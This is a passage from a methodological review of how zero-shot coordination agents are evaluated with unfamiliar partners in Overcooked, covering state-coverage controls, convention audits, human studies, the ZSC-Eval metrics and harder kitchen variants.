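- **Checkpoints.** Save weaker copies by the same rule, preferably based on score, and compare the resulting ranges of skill.

The second agent is a state-augmented self-play agent with the same training budget, including the games used to fill the pool. It has no partner population, so it shows how well an agent can perform with state coverage alone.

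A researcher can make this second control stricter by filling the pool from games between the new agent and its own varied partners. The self-play agent then starts from the same situations that the diverse population produced, but continues with a copy of itself. If the new agent still does better with unfamiliar partners, training with partners that keep to their own habits probably helped. If the two agents tie, the population may have helped only by supplying unfamiliar situations.

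If the result is a tie, building a varied population may still be a good way to widen coverage. The paper should then present that as the method's benefit, and compare the compute it needs with that of restarting self-play from stored states.

The results of the two controls can also differ by kitchen. An agent might tie with state-augmented self-play in Forced Coordination but beat it in Coordination Ring. Averaging the kitchens would hide this difference, which we would expect if conventions matter only where the map allows several of them.

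These comparisons should use cross-play scores as well as gaps. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, MEP agents had a gap of only 5 points in Forced Coordination, but they averaged 43 points with unfamiliar partners. The gap was small because they also scored poorly with copies of themselves.

### Which controls the 2026 papers include

Kang and colleagues' method, State-Blocked Coordination, picks a situation from earlier games and penalises the simulated partner for getting close to it, so the partner must find another way to cook. The final agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these "blocked" partners. A partner that cannot use its usual route may adopt a new convention, but it also takes the agent to parts of the kitchen the agent would otherwise rarely visit. Tests of this method therefore need a control for state coverage more than tests of most other methods do.

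Its cross-play scores are high. The table compares it with three of the paper's baselines. One of them, E3T, pairs an agent with a copy of itself that acts at random 30 percent of the time, and trains the agent to predict its partner's next action.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | E3T | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 165 | 227 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 98 | 166 | 316 |
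| Forced Coordination | 10 | 105 | 140 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 38 | 107 | 168 |

Compute does not explain state blocking's lead, since the method used only 30 million steps, including those for the blocked partners. Fictitious Co-Play used 30 million steps to train its final agent, plus 30 million for each of the ten self-play runs that supplied its partners. Two other baselines used 100 million and 3 billion steps. Tuning was less even, because the researchers chose state blocking's penalty strength and number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen.

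The Fictitious Co-Play baseline may be weaker than the original. It used ten self-play runs instead of 32, and copies were saved after 10, 20 and 30 million steps, so it had no untrained partners and, if the agents learned quickly, possibly no half-skilled ones. Given how much worse the original agent did without its weaker partners, this could explain some of the lead. The MEP baseline had a population of only four.

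The paper includes a useful test in which the researchers switched off the objective by setting the penalty to zero and left the rest of the method in place. Cross-play fell to its lowest level in all four kitchens where they tried this, so the blocked partners clearly contributed something. The test does not show whether they contributed new conventions or new situations, because setting the penalty to zero removes both.

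E3T is the baseline closest to a coverage control, since random actions disturb the game without introducing a new convention. It raised the cross-play score from 10 to 105 points in Forced Coordination but made little difference in Counter Circuit. But random actions tend to move a team only a short way from its usual play, while state augmentation can start a game well into another pair's routine. So E3T's low score in Counter Circuit does not show that coverage is unimportant there.

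The pattern of self-play scores fits the coverage explanation. State blocking raised these scores in Counter Circuit, from 158 to 246, and in the Coordination Ring, from 287 to 333, but not in Forced Coordination. State augmentation had also raised them in the first two kitchens and left them unchanged in the third. Agents that see more of a kitchen may find better ways to cook in it. This is only suggestive, since varied partners could have the same effect. A state-augmented baseline would have tested the coverage explanation directly.

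Other 2026 papers leave the same question open. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) compares its agent with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and GAMMA, a method that generates partners from a learned model of play. One of its three kitchens is Forced Coordination, which it uses because good scores there require teamwork. That is also the kitchen where better coverage closed nearly all of the gap in Gessler and colleagues' experiment. *PopGen* compares its counts of who does each job with those for self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP.

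*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* comes closer, because one of its baselines is a self-play agent trained across many kitchens, which widens coverage without a partner population. But the paper's own agent differs from that baseline in more than its partners' conventions, since its population includes early, middle and late copies and it also learns to predict the next state of the game. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play performance, so the agent's lead over the baseline can't be attributed to partner variety alone.

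None of these four comparisons includes state-augmented self-play as a baseline, and training time is unlikely to be the reason. State augmentation needs the same number of training steps as ordinary self-play, plus the games that fill the pool. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary self-play run took about an hour and a half per kitchen, and Fictitious Co-Play took more than three hours.

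## Finding the conventions that decide the score in each kitchen

An agent can outscore both control agents by luck. A small kitchen allows only a few workable conventions, so the agent may have happened to learn one that people adopt easily.

Suppose two training methods each produce an agent that always walks in one direction around the Coordination Ring. If each direction is equally likely, the two agents will walk in different directions half the time. If people find one direction easier to work with, the agent that walks that way will score higher in those comparisons even when the methods are equally good. Testing agents from several training runs of each method reduces this risk. Finding out which conventions affect the score, and which of them each agent has learned, also helps.

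### What the players have to agree on

In the Coordination Ring, the main choice is the direction of travel. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* describes efficient play there as using both pots while the chefs move in compatible directions. The direction can differ from one job to the next, so a single label for the whole game would miss this difference. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their agent trained with a human model kept to the shorter path when fetching soup with a plate, even if a person was in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

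In Asymmetric Advantages, the players can use one pot or both. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents kept to the top pot, while their agent trained with a human model learned to use either. Yu and colleagues saw a similar problem in Many Orders, a three-pot kitchen they built. With human partners, agents from Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and TrajeDi collected 1.3 to 2.0 soups per game from the middle pot, and their teams scored 317 to 324 points. The HSP agent collected 5.6 soups per game from that pot, and its teams scored 383 points.

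In Asymmetric Advantages, a lucky match between an agent's conventions and its partner's can change which agent ranks higher. Sarkar and colleagues found that with a partner from population-based training, the CoMeDi agent's team served 5.27 dishes and the self-play agent's team served 2.51. With Carroll and colleagues' human-trained agent as the partner, CoMeDi's score fell to 2.94 and self-play's rose to 4.52. After looking at the recorded games, Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the partners' conventions had "just coincidentally aligned" with those of the agents that did best. If they had tested with only one of these partners, either agent could have ranked higher, depending on the partner.

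In Counter Circuit, players can carry onions around the counter or pass them across it. Passing works only if the other player picks the onions up. In Yu and colleagues' human study, the HSP agent passed onions successfully more often than the other agents and scored significantly higher in this kitchen. All the methods scored about the same in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. Passing probably contributed to the higher score, but the study did not test it separately from the agent's other habits.

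Changing the map or the recipes can add conventions. *CooT* (2025) uses a variant of Forced Coordination in which both players can reach the onions and pots, and a version of Coordination Ring with five soup recipes instead of one.

### A fixed route in the COLE study

The human study of COLE provides the clearest case of an agent benefiting from an easy convention. Li and colleagues recruited 148 people from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and excluded 18 for problems such as incomplete questionnaires. Of the 130 who remained, 70 had never played the commercial game and seven considered themselves experts.

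Each participant played with the COLE agent and one other agent, which the researchers chose at random from self-play, population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP. They played ten games of about 400 steps each, one with each agent in each of the five original kitchens. Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, but the order of the two agents within each kitchen was random. Participants could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats. They earned 50 yuan, plus 5 yuan for each kitchen where they reached a target score.

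After each game, participants rated the agent's teamwork, its contribution and how well they understood its intentions. At the end, they compared the two agents on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average answers, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Values above 0.5 favour COLE.

| Question | COLE vs self-play | COLE vs population-based training | COLE vs Fictitious Co-Play | COLE vs MEP |
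|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent cooperates more fluently? | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Which agent did you prefer playing with? | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Which agent did you understand better? | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The 0.68 for preference over MEP corresponds to about 5.1 on the seven-point scale, where 4 means no preference, if the researchers rescaled the answers evenly. It does not mean that 68 percent of people preferred COLE. It comes from only about a quarter of the participants, since each person met one of the four other agents.

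These answers cover all five kitchens together, and results for individual kitchens were more mixed. Li and colleagues plot the human scores and describe them in the text. COLE was clearly ahead in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, every method except self-play scored about equally well. In Coordination Ring, MEP finished slightly ahead of COLE in both game score and participants' ratings.

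In recorded games from the Coordination Ring, the researchers saw that the MEP agent consistently took an anticlockwise route, which people quickly learned and adapted to. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts. COLE was a slightly worse partner than MEP in this kitchen.

Games between agents gave the opposite ranking. When each agent played with the other methods' agents in the Coordination Ring, MEP averaged 125 points, the lowest of the five methods, and COLE averaged 166, the highest. COLE also scored higher than MEP there when paired with the human proxy. Unlike people, these partners could not learn MEP's route during the game.

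Li and colleagues say that MEP's predictability gave participants a mistaken impression of its contribution and teamwork. But MEP's teams also scored slightly more, so its fixed route may have made it a better partner in that kitchen. This is a problem for the diversity claim, because MEP rewards variety among its training partners, yet this agent did well with people by sticking to one route. Another MEP training run might have produced an agent that behaved differently.

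The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not count routes or test a clockwise version of the agent. They also say that people adapted "by selecting the opposite direction", which is puzzling because two chefs walking opposite ways round a ring will meet. People may have used the opposite side of the ring instead, and labelling each trip would show what they did.

### The conventions people followed with CoMeDi

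Sarkar and colleagues labeled conventions in their human study. They recruited 25 people through the recruitment website Prolific and tested four agents, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. In each kitchen, participants played two games alone and then two 40-second games with each agent, meeting the agents in random order.

The table gives average dishes served per game. ADAP rewards partners for choosing different actions in the same situation. XP is CoMeDi without mixed-play, the part of its training that starts from positions mixed teams have reached.

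| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| XP | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

CoMeDi's lead was significant in both kitchens. For comparison, eight other people played in person with an expert human who had practised adapting to different styles of play. They averaged 3.25 dishes in the Coordination Ring, significantly below CoMeDi's score, but only just ($p = 0.045$). In Cramped Room, both CoMeDi and XP beat the expert by a clearer margin.

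This comparison is weaker than the one between the agents because it involves different people playing in a different setting. The eight played with the expert after they had played with all the agents, so practice should have raised the expert's score.

To find out whether people used several conventions, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise which of CoMeDi's eight training conventions a game situation belonged to. They applied it to 5,000 situations from the CoMeDi agent's games with people in each kitchen. The classifier gave one convention a probability above 50 percent in 2,349 situations in the Coordination Ring and 2,124 in Cramped Room. The table shows how those situations split among the conventions.

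| Convention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% | 15% |
| Cramped Room | 5% | 25% | 0% | 1% | 45% | 11% | 4% | 9% |

In the Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 players followed convention 1 most often, three followed convention 8 and two followed convention 3. None of them kept to a single convention throughout. In Cramped Room, 16 players mostly followed convention 5, eight followed convention 2 and one followed convention 6.

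People varied, but most favoured the same convention. In the Coordination Ring, ordinary self-play had also found that convention, yet the self-play agent scored lowest there, so learning the most popular convention was not enough to score well. Sarkar and colleagues say CoMeDi succeeded because it had learned several conventions and could cope when people departed from them.

The XP agent's score suggests that the second ability mattered a lot. XP also trained with eight partners chosen for their incompatibility, but its teams served 1.2 fewer dishes than CoMeDi's in the Coordination Ring. Mixed-play makes partners more cooperative and widens state coverage, so the study can't show how much each effect contributed.

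The percentages also depend on the agent and the classifier. CoMeDi helped create every situation in the sample, so it may have drawn people towards conventions it had already learned. The classifier could recognise only the eight training conventions, so any other convention people used could not have appeared in the table. It also left more than half of the situations without a confident label.

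### A convention missing from the population

In Yu and colleagues' Distant Tomato kitchen, the Fictitious Co-Play training partners cooked only onion soup, so the training population lacked a convention that people use. Onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are farther away.

When paired with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, Fictitious Co-Play scored 15.6 points, MEP 20.1 and TrajeDi 23.3, or about one soup per game. HSP, which had trained with partners that had varied preferences, scored 277.9.

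The same difference appeared on a smaller scale when the agents played with people. The researchers divided 60 volunteers into five groups, one for each kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents, then tried to score as many points as possible. In the second stage of the Distant Tomato games, the HSP agent averaged 1.41 correct additions to a partly filled tomato pot per game and 0.21 wrong ones. The other three agents never made a correct addition and each averaged about 0.4 wrong ones per game.

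When people preferred onions, however, Fictitious Co-Play scored 344 points and HSP scored 340. If everyone in the study had cooked onion soup, the average score would not have shown that only one agent could follow a change of plan.

This is better evidence for a diversity objective than a higher overall average would be, because HSP improved most with a convention that the other populations lacked. But Yu and colleagues designed both the kitchen and the events that HSP's partners could favour, so the example does not show that HSP would help in a kitchen where people differ in ways those events do not cover.

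### How to audit the conventions

A convention audit compares what the training partners do, what people do and how the agent responds. It has four steps.

1. **Name the conventions.** Watch games between people and games between agents, and list the choices that both players have to coordinate. To check that two conventions are really different, pair a simulated partner that follows one with a partner that follows the other. If their score is about as high as when both follow the same convention, treat the two as one. This is the test behind CoMeDi.

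2. **Label the recordings.** Write a rule for each kitchen before comparing the agents, and label short stretches of play because players can switch during a game. Include an "unclear" label. A second person should label a sample by eye to check the rule.

| Kitchen | Convention | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Clockwise or anticlockwise | Net direction of each trip between the ingredients and the pots |
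| Asymmetric Advantages | One pot or both | Which pots each player fills and empties, by starting side |
| Counter Circuit | Carrying or passing | Share of cooked onions that one player put on the counter and the other picked up |
| Distant Tomato | Onion or tomato soup | First ingredient in each pot and whether the other player matches it |

Event counts can identify some conventions, such as passing and recipe choices. Yu and colleagues' software records when a player puts an item on a counter, picks one up or ruins a soup with the wrong ingredient. But two players can walk opposite ways round the Coordination Ring and produce identical counts, so finding the conventions in that kitchen also requires a record of movement.

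The starting side matters in Asymmetric Advantages because it changes each player's job. When Li and colleagues tested self-play, population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP with a human proxy, all four scored about a third as much from the left side as from the right, while COLE did well from both.

3. **Compare the frequencies.** Work out how often each convention appears in the training population and among people. Recordings of people playing with other people are useful here because no agent has influenced their choices. Then calculate how often the agent responds compatibly to each convention. An agent may have trained with anticlockwise partners and still walk clockwise when it meets one.

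4. **Score each convention separately.** Report the average score and the number of people for each one. Scores from human games can mislead because players choose their own conventions. People who pass onions in Counter Circuit may simply be better players, for example. Pairing the agent with simulated partners that each keep to one convention avoids this problem, although it can't show how a person would adapt.

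If variety in training causes an agent's lead, the lead should be largest with partners who use conventions that were in its training population but not in the older method's. HSP's results in Distant Tomato fit this prediction. A lead that appears only with the convention both populations contained needs another explanation, such as greater skill.

### An average that hides a failure

Suppose a researcher compares an old agent and a new agent in the Coordination Ring with 25 people, 20 of whom prefer to walk clockwise and five anticlockwise. Both agents average 120 points, so the researcher reports a tie, but the audit shows a difference between them.

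| | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the new agent's training partners | 95% | 5% |
| Share of people | 80% | 20% |
| New agent's compatible trips | 97% | 15% |
| New agent's score | 140 | 40 |
| Old agent's score | 120 | 120 |

The new agent's average is

$$0.8 \times 140 + 0.2 \times 40 = 120$$

The new agent delivers one more soup than the old agent with most people, but four fewer with those who walk anticlockwise. It earns 40 points with them, less than the 50 or so that one person could earn alone in this kitchen. It probably does badly with these players because only one in 20 of its training partners walked anticlockwise.

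The tie also depends on who signed up. If 90 percent of participants walked clockwise, the new agent would win by 130 points to 120. If only 60 percent did, it would lose by 100 to 120. The study would support opposite conclusions about the diversity objective, even though the agents were the same.

In a real study, some anticlockwise players would give way to the new agent after a few games, which would raise its score and make the failure harder to see. The researcher could still find it in the movement records, which would show five people changing direction while the agent kept going the same way.

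With only five people in the smaller group, the estimate of 40 points would be rough. The researcher could check it by running several hundred games with a simulated partner that always walks anticlockwise.

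## Choosing simulated partners that are hard to play with

A partner that always walks anticlockwise is useful because it can expose a failure in the agent. The simulated partners that researchers use before a human study are often less demanding. Some are made with the same method as the training population, so the agent has already practised with similar partners. Researchers also commonly use a single human proxy, which has only one style of play. An agent can do well with either and still be a poor teammate for many people.

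### New partners from the training recipe

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, tested how much partners produced by the same training method differ. They compared MEP populations with different random starting values, training settings and network architectures by counting events such as picking up onions and serving soup. The populations behaved much alike, so an agent trained with one would encounter little new behavior in another.

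Test partners can also come from rival methods. Kang and colleagues paired each method's agent with partners trained by the other methods, in all five original kitchens, and left same-method pairings out of the averages. This avoids testing an agent with partners from its own method, but each method's average then covers a different set of partners.

Suppose every agent scores 200 points with method A's partners, 100 with method B's and 150 with method C's. If each agent's average excludes partners from its own method, A's agent averages 125 and B's averages 175. B's agent looks 50 points better only because its average leaves out the hardest partners. Kang and colleagues also show the score for each pairing, so readers can compare two agents with the same partners. A cleaner test would use partners from a method that none of the compared agents trained with.

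### The 2019 human proxy

The human proxy avoids this problem for most methods because it learned from recordings of people. Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. After discarding incomplete and very weak games, they had between 12 recordings (Forced Coordination) and 17 (Asymmetric Advantages) per kitchen. The proxy learned from half of them, or about six games in Forced Coordination.

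The proxy is a small neural network that predicts which action a person would take next. Its input is 64 numbers describing the current situation, such as where the nearest onion is relative to the player. If the proxy stays in the same position for three or more steps, a rule makes it act at random to get unstuck.

The researchers trained five versions of the proxy and five of the imitator, the agents' practice partner. They then chose one of each by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher, reasoning that an imitator usually plays a little worse than the person it copies. A different choice could have changed the agents' scores, so testing with all five proxies would be worthwhile.

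The imitators played poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so a low team score in those layouts may reflect the proxy's mistakes more than the agent's. The proxy also cannot learn during a game, because its input describes only the present moment. In Cramped Room, self-play agents carrying soup kept to one route even when a person stood in the way. People worked this out and moved aside, but a proxy would keep blocking the route, which can make a rigid agent look worse than it would be with people.

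Carroll and colleagues suspected this was why their human-trained agent had a smaller lead with real players than in simulation. The simulated test probably also favoured that agent, because it had trained with an imitator built the same way as the proxy. The researchers acknowledged that this imitator was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

### Generating partners with different preferences

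ZSC-Eval replaces the single proxy with a set of partners that prefer different jobs. "ZSC" stands for zero-shot coordination, the field's term for cooperating with a new partner without practice. To create a partner, Wang and colleagues add private bonuses and penalties to the game's reward:

$$r_w = r + \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j$$

Here $r$ is the normal reward, $\phi_j$ is 1 when event $j$ happens and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the partner's weight for that event. For example, taking an onion from the dispenser can have a weight of −20, 0 or 10, and delivering a soup can have −20 or 0. At most three events have a nonzero weight, to rule out very odd behaviour.

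Suppose a partner has a weight of −20 for delivering soup. It gains nothing by delivering a soup itself, because the penalty cancels the 20 points the team earns. But it still gains 20 points when the agent delivers one, so it should learn to leave deliveries to the agent.

The partner learns alongside a teammate that receives only the normal reward. This teammate becomes an approximate best response to the partner. The researchers discarded any partner that could not deliver a single soup with its best response, and they generated up to 194 candidates this way.

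Many of these candidates resemble one another, and even partners that behave differently may need the same help. One might load the pots from the left and another from the right, but both need a teammate who serves. Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners whose best responses differ. They call the measure best-response diversity, or BR-Div:

$$\text{BR-Div}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M) = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$$

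The vector $\theta_i$ lists how often each event happens when the best response to partner $\pi_i$ plays with that partner. The determinant $\det(K)$ is zero when two best responses do the same jobs in the same proportions, and it grows as the best responses become less alike.

For two partners, with each vector scaled to length 1, the determinant is $1 - (\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2)^2$. Suppose the vectors record only onions loaded and soups served. A partner that never serves needs a best response of (0, 1), and a partner that only serves needs (1, 0), so their diversity is 1. Two partners that never serve both need (0, 1), so their diversity is 0. If the second partner instead needs a best response that does both jobs, (0.6, 0.8), the diversity is 0.36.

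There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the toolkit draws many at random, favouring those with high determinants, and keeps the best. It then adds earlier, weaker copies of the chosen partners, which score about half as much with the same best responses. The agents in the study faced 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen, and played 50 games with each.

The final score is best-response proximity, or BR-Prox. With two players, it is

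$$\text{BR-Prox}(a) = \underset{i}{\text{Aggr}}\;\frac{J(a,\pi_i)}{J(b_i,\pi_i)}$$

where $b_i$ is the best response to partner $\pi_i$ and "Aggr" is a way of averaging. Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the ratios and averages the rest. The table gives an invented example with four partners.

| Partner | Best response's score | Agent X | Agent Y | Ratio for X | Ratio for Y |
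|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 270 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 140 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 36 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The agents have nearly the same average score, at 110 and 109 points. Y has a higher BR-Prox, 0.75 to X's 0.55, because X earned most of its points with the partner that makes high scores possible.

But BR-Prox leaves out X's failure with partner 4. If X had scored 18 points with that partner instead of none, its BR-Prox would still be 0.55. An agent can fail with almost a quarter of its partners without affecting this average. The researchers also recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the ratios, but that range leaves out the same failures, so a paper also needs to show the result for each partner.

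BR-Prox also doesn't subtract what the partner could earn alone. If a partner earns 90 points alone and 110 with its best response, an agent that stands still out of the way gets a BR-Prox of 0.82. The normalised score, which subtracts the 90 points, would be 0.

### How the ranking changed

To test whether these partners predict results with people, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 participants through a university platform and kept valid data from 145. Each person played 14 games of 400 steps, one with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The published comparison ranks five methods from 1 (best) to 5.

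| Kitchen | Test partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people | Agreement without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
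| | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Self-play came last every time, which made all the tests look more accurate, so the last column repeats the calculation without it.

Self-play agents were poor substitutes for people. In Counter Circuit, COLE came first in the ranking from self-play agents but fourth in the human ranking, and with self-play removed from both rankings, one was nearly the reverse of the other. The evidence for using ZSC-Eval instead of the human proxy is weaker. Their rankings were identical in the Coordination Ring and differed in Counter Circuit only in whether HSP or MEP came first.

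Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders. A random order would reach an agreement of 0.80 or more one time in six, and would match exactly, as in Counter Circuit, one time in 24. The ranks also don't show whether neighbouring methods were several soups apart or nearly tied.

The human ranking may not be stable either. COLE was clearly ahead of MEP in Counter Circuit in Li and colleagues' earlier study, but finished behind it in Wang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues retrained COLE with a simpler way of rating its strategies, which may explain part of the change.

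HSP came first in 48 percent of ZSC-Eval's comparisons across nine kitchens and three population sizes, and MEP in 30 percent. But HSP had an advantage because it trains with partners that, like ZSC-Eval's, have private rewards for game events. Wang and colleagues describe the two procedures as analogous, apart from how they select partners and a tighter limit on the rewards. HSP's lead could come partly from familiarity with this kind of partner. In the Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP one place higher than people did, which fits this explanation, though the human proxy made the same error.

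Tests with the toolkit also showed that all the methods fell further short of the best response with skilled partners than with weaker ones. Larger training populations also helped less when partners were skilled. Raw scores can hide this, because a skilled partner raises the team's total even if the agent wastes much of the partner's help.

### Unit tests and what average reward missed

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, took a different approach, borrowed from software engineering. Instead of scoring whole games, they put the agent in a specific situation where the right move is obvious to a person and checked whether the agent made it within a time limit. They wrote three kinds of test:

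- State tests check whether the agent copes with an unusual situation, whoever its partner is. For example, it should pick up a finished soup that someone has left on a counter.
- Partner tests check whether it responds sensibly to what the partner is doing, such as moving aside when it blocks someone who is carrying soup.
- Memory tests involve a partner that stands still or acts at random. The agent has to notice this over several steps and take over the partner's jobs.

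The researchers built four new kitchens and varied the starting positions in each test, because small, irrelevant changes can alter what a trained agent does. An agent's score was the share of tests it passed over 50 attempts. They also measured its average reward with 20 simulated partners. Ten imitated people, and ten were planning models with adjustable habits, such as how often they pause or give way.

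None of the trained agents scored above 65 percent on the tests. The table compares how three changes in training affected reward and test results.

| Change in training | Average reward | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start games from situations in human recordings | Unchanged with imitators as training partners, lower with planning models | Higher in almost every category |
| Train with one planning model instead of one imitator | Almost the same | Higher on state tests, similar or lower on the others |
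| Train with a mix of imitators and planning models instead of imitators alone | Clearly higher | About the same |

A researcher judging by average reward would have rejected the first change, although it made agents better at handling unusual situations. The researcher would also have preferred the mixed population. Knott and colleagues think this population probably did well because the test partners were the same mix of imitators and planning models. The whole gain came from one kitchen, Bottleneck, where a narrow corridor lets only one chef through at a time.

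The tests also exposed weaknesses in the imitators. Averaged over the four kitchens, the best imitators earned 71.8 points with the test partners, less than a third of a soup behind the 77.7 earned by planning models fitted to human play. Yet the imitators passed only 21 percent of the state tests, compared with 81 percent for the planning models, even though each imitator had learned from about 15 recordings, roughly twice as many as a 2019 proxy. A proxy can therefore earn a normal score and still behave unlike a person when something unusual happens.

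Unit tests are less useful for studying conventions. Knott and colleagues left out situations where the right move depends on the partner's preferences, such as whether to fetch a plate or an onion when either would do, and those are the situations where players need a convention. For evaluating a diversity claim, the tests are more useful as a check on state coverage. If a new agent improves only on the state tests, its varied partners may have helped mainly by exposing it to more situations.

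### Difficult partners that still cooperate

A researcher could also let a program search for partners that an agent plays badly with. Knott and colleagues warn that an unrestricted search is useless in Overcooked, because it could return a partner that stands at the serving point and stops any team from scoring. The program has to search only among partners that a good teammate could succeed with.

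*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) finds difficult partners using a generative model that can produce only cooperative ones. An adversary searches the model's range for partners that challenge the agent, and the agent learns to play with them. This agent did better with new human partners than agents trained with earlier methods. The same search could also test finished agents, but the comparison would be fair only if none of them had trained with partners from that generator.

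The best response's score is a simple check on whether a difficult partner is fair. If the best response scores 240 points with a partner and the agent scores 60, the agent could have played much better. If the best response scores only 40, the partner is probably just obstructive. ZSC-Eval requires only a single delivery, which is lenient. A stricter test would require the best response to score well above what either player could earn alone.

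Several recent papers use partners with private preferences, as ZSC-Eval does. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selects 12 partners from 60 candidates in each Overcooked kitchen and runs ten games with each partner. The agent plays five games from each starting position, which matters because some agents are much weaker on one side of a kitchen. The paper reports average reward, so partners that allow high scores still affect the result more.

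*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) also tests with new partners of this type, although the same type is among the three partner populations it uses. Its more demanding test switches the partner's strategy halfway through a game by replacing the partner. A version of the agent that could not update its initial estimate of its partner's strategy scored much lower in the second half. People change their approach during a game, and playing with a fixed proxy never requires an agent to adapt to such changes.

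*Beyond Partner Diversity* reports results with familiar partners separately from results with partners that play in unfamiliar, artificial styles. This makes it easier to see whether an agent keeps its lead with partners unlike those it trained with.

### Behaviours missing from the test

In all of these tests, someone has to decide which differences between partners count. *PopGen*, for example, uses four scripted Overcooked partners. One only loads the pot, one fetches a dish and serves, one loads and starts the pot but never serves, and one waits at the pot to serve. These partners differ in which jobs they do, so an agent could pass with all four and still collide with anyone who walks the other way around a ring-shaped kitchen.

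ZSC-Eval has a similar gap. Its list of events includes movement, but with a weight of zero and no record of direction, so no partner gets a bonus for walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The selection step could even remove this variety if it arose by chance. If the best responses to a clockwise and an anticlockwise partner load and serve equally often, they have the same event counts and a diversity of zero, so the toolkit would avoid choosing both partners.

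Putting items on counters and picking them up also have zero weight, although passing onions across the counter is a central convention in Counter Circuit. The toolkit counts these events when it compares best responses, and in the Coordination Ring the partners it chose used the counters more than partners chosen for differences in their own behavior. It can therefore select partners that happen to use counters, but it does not create partners that are rewarded for using them.

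Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers must choose the events by hand, that no list is likely to be complete, and that the resulting partners may not fully represent real ones. The problem is worse when a training method uses a similar list, as HSP does. If both lists leave out direction of travel, the agent may never learn to handle it, and the test will not reveal the failure.

A convention audit can identify conventions that people use but the generated set lacks, such as the two directions of travel in the Coordination Ring. Someone who did not design the method can then write a partner by hand for each missing convention.

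## Using kitchens that demand more coordination

A hand-written partner can follow only the conventions that a kitchen allows, and the original kitchens allow few. Both chefs see the whole map and cook the same soup every time, so neither needs information from the other. Researchers have made the test harder by hiding information from one player, which tests whether strangers can inform each other. They have also moved the agent to a kitchen it has never seen, which tests whether its teamwork carries over, but also whether it can navigate the new layout.

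A harder kitchen doesn't necessarily test how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners. *DuoCook* (2026) introduces 20 new kitchens with features such as shared equipment and changing terrain, and five vision-language models completed only 7.5 to 35 percent of the orders. But a single model controls both chefs, so the low scores reflect trouble with planning and scheduling, not with an unfamiliar teammate.

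### Hiding the recipe from one player

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 after concluding that the original kitchens mostly test state coverage. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it on a block called the recipe indicator. In their experiments, each chef saw only two squares in every direction, so a chef far from the indicator could not read it. Chefs started in random positions, and the game picked a new recipe after each correct delivery.

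For a kitchen to be a hard test, one player has to know something that affects the score and that the other cannot work out alone, which here is the recipe. A limited view alone is not enough. In the five original kitchens, self-play agents with a limited view did about as well as earlier agents that could see everything.

The game also takes away 20 points for a wrong dish. Without this penalty, a cook could ignore the partner, make the two possible soups in turn and still earn points for about half of them. With it, a cook who guesses between two recipes earns on average

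$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times (-20) = 0$$

points per dish. A team that does nothing also scores zero, so zero is a natural floor, and a negative score means the players would have done better to stand still.

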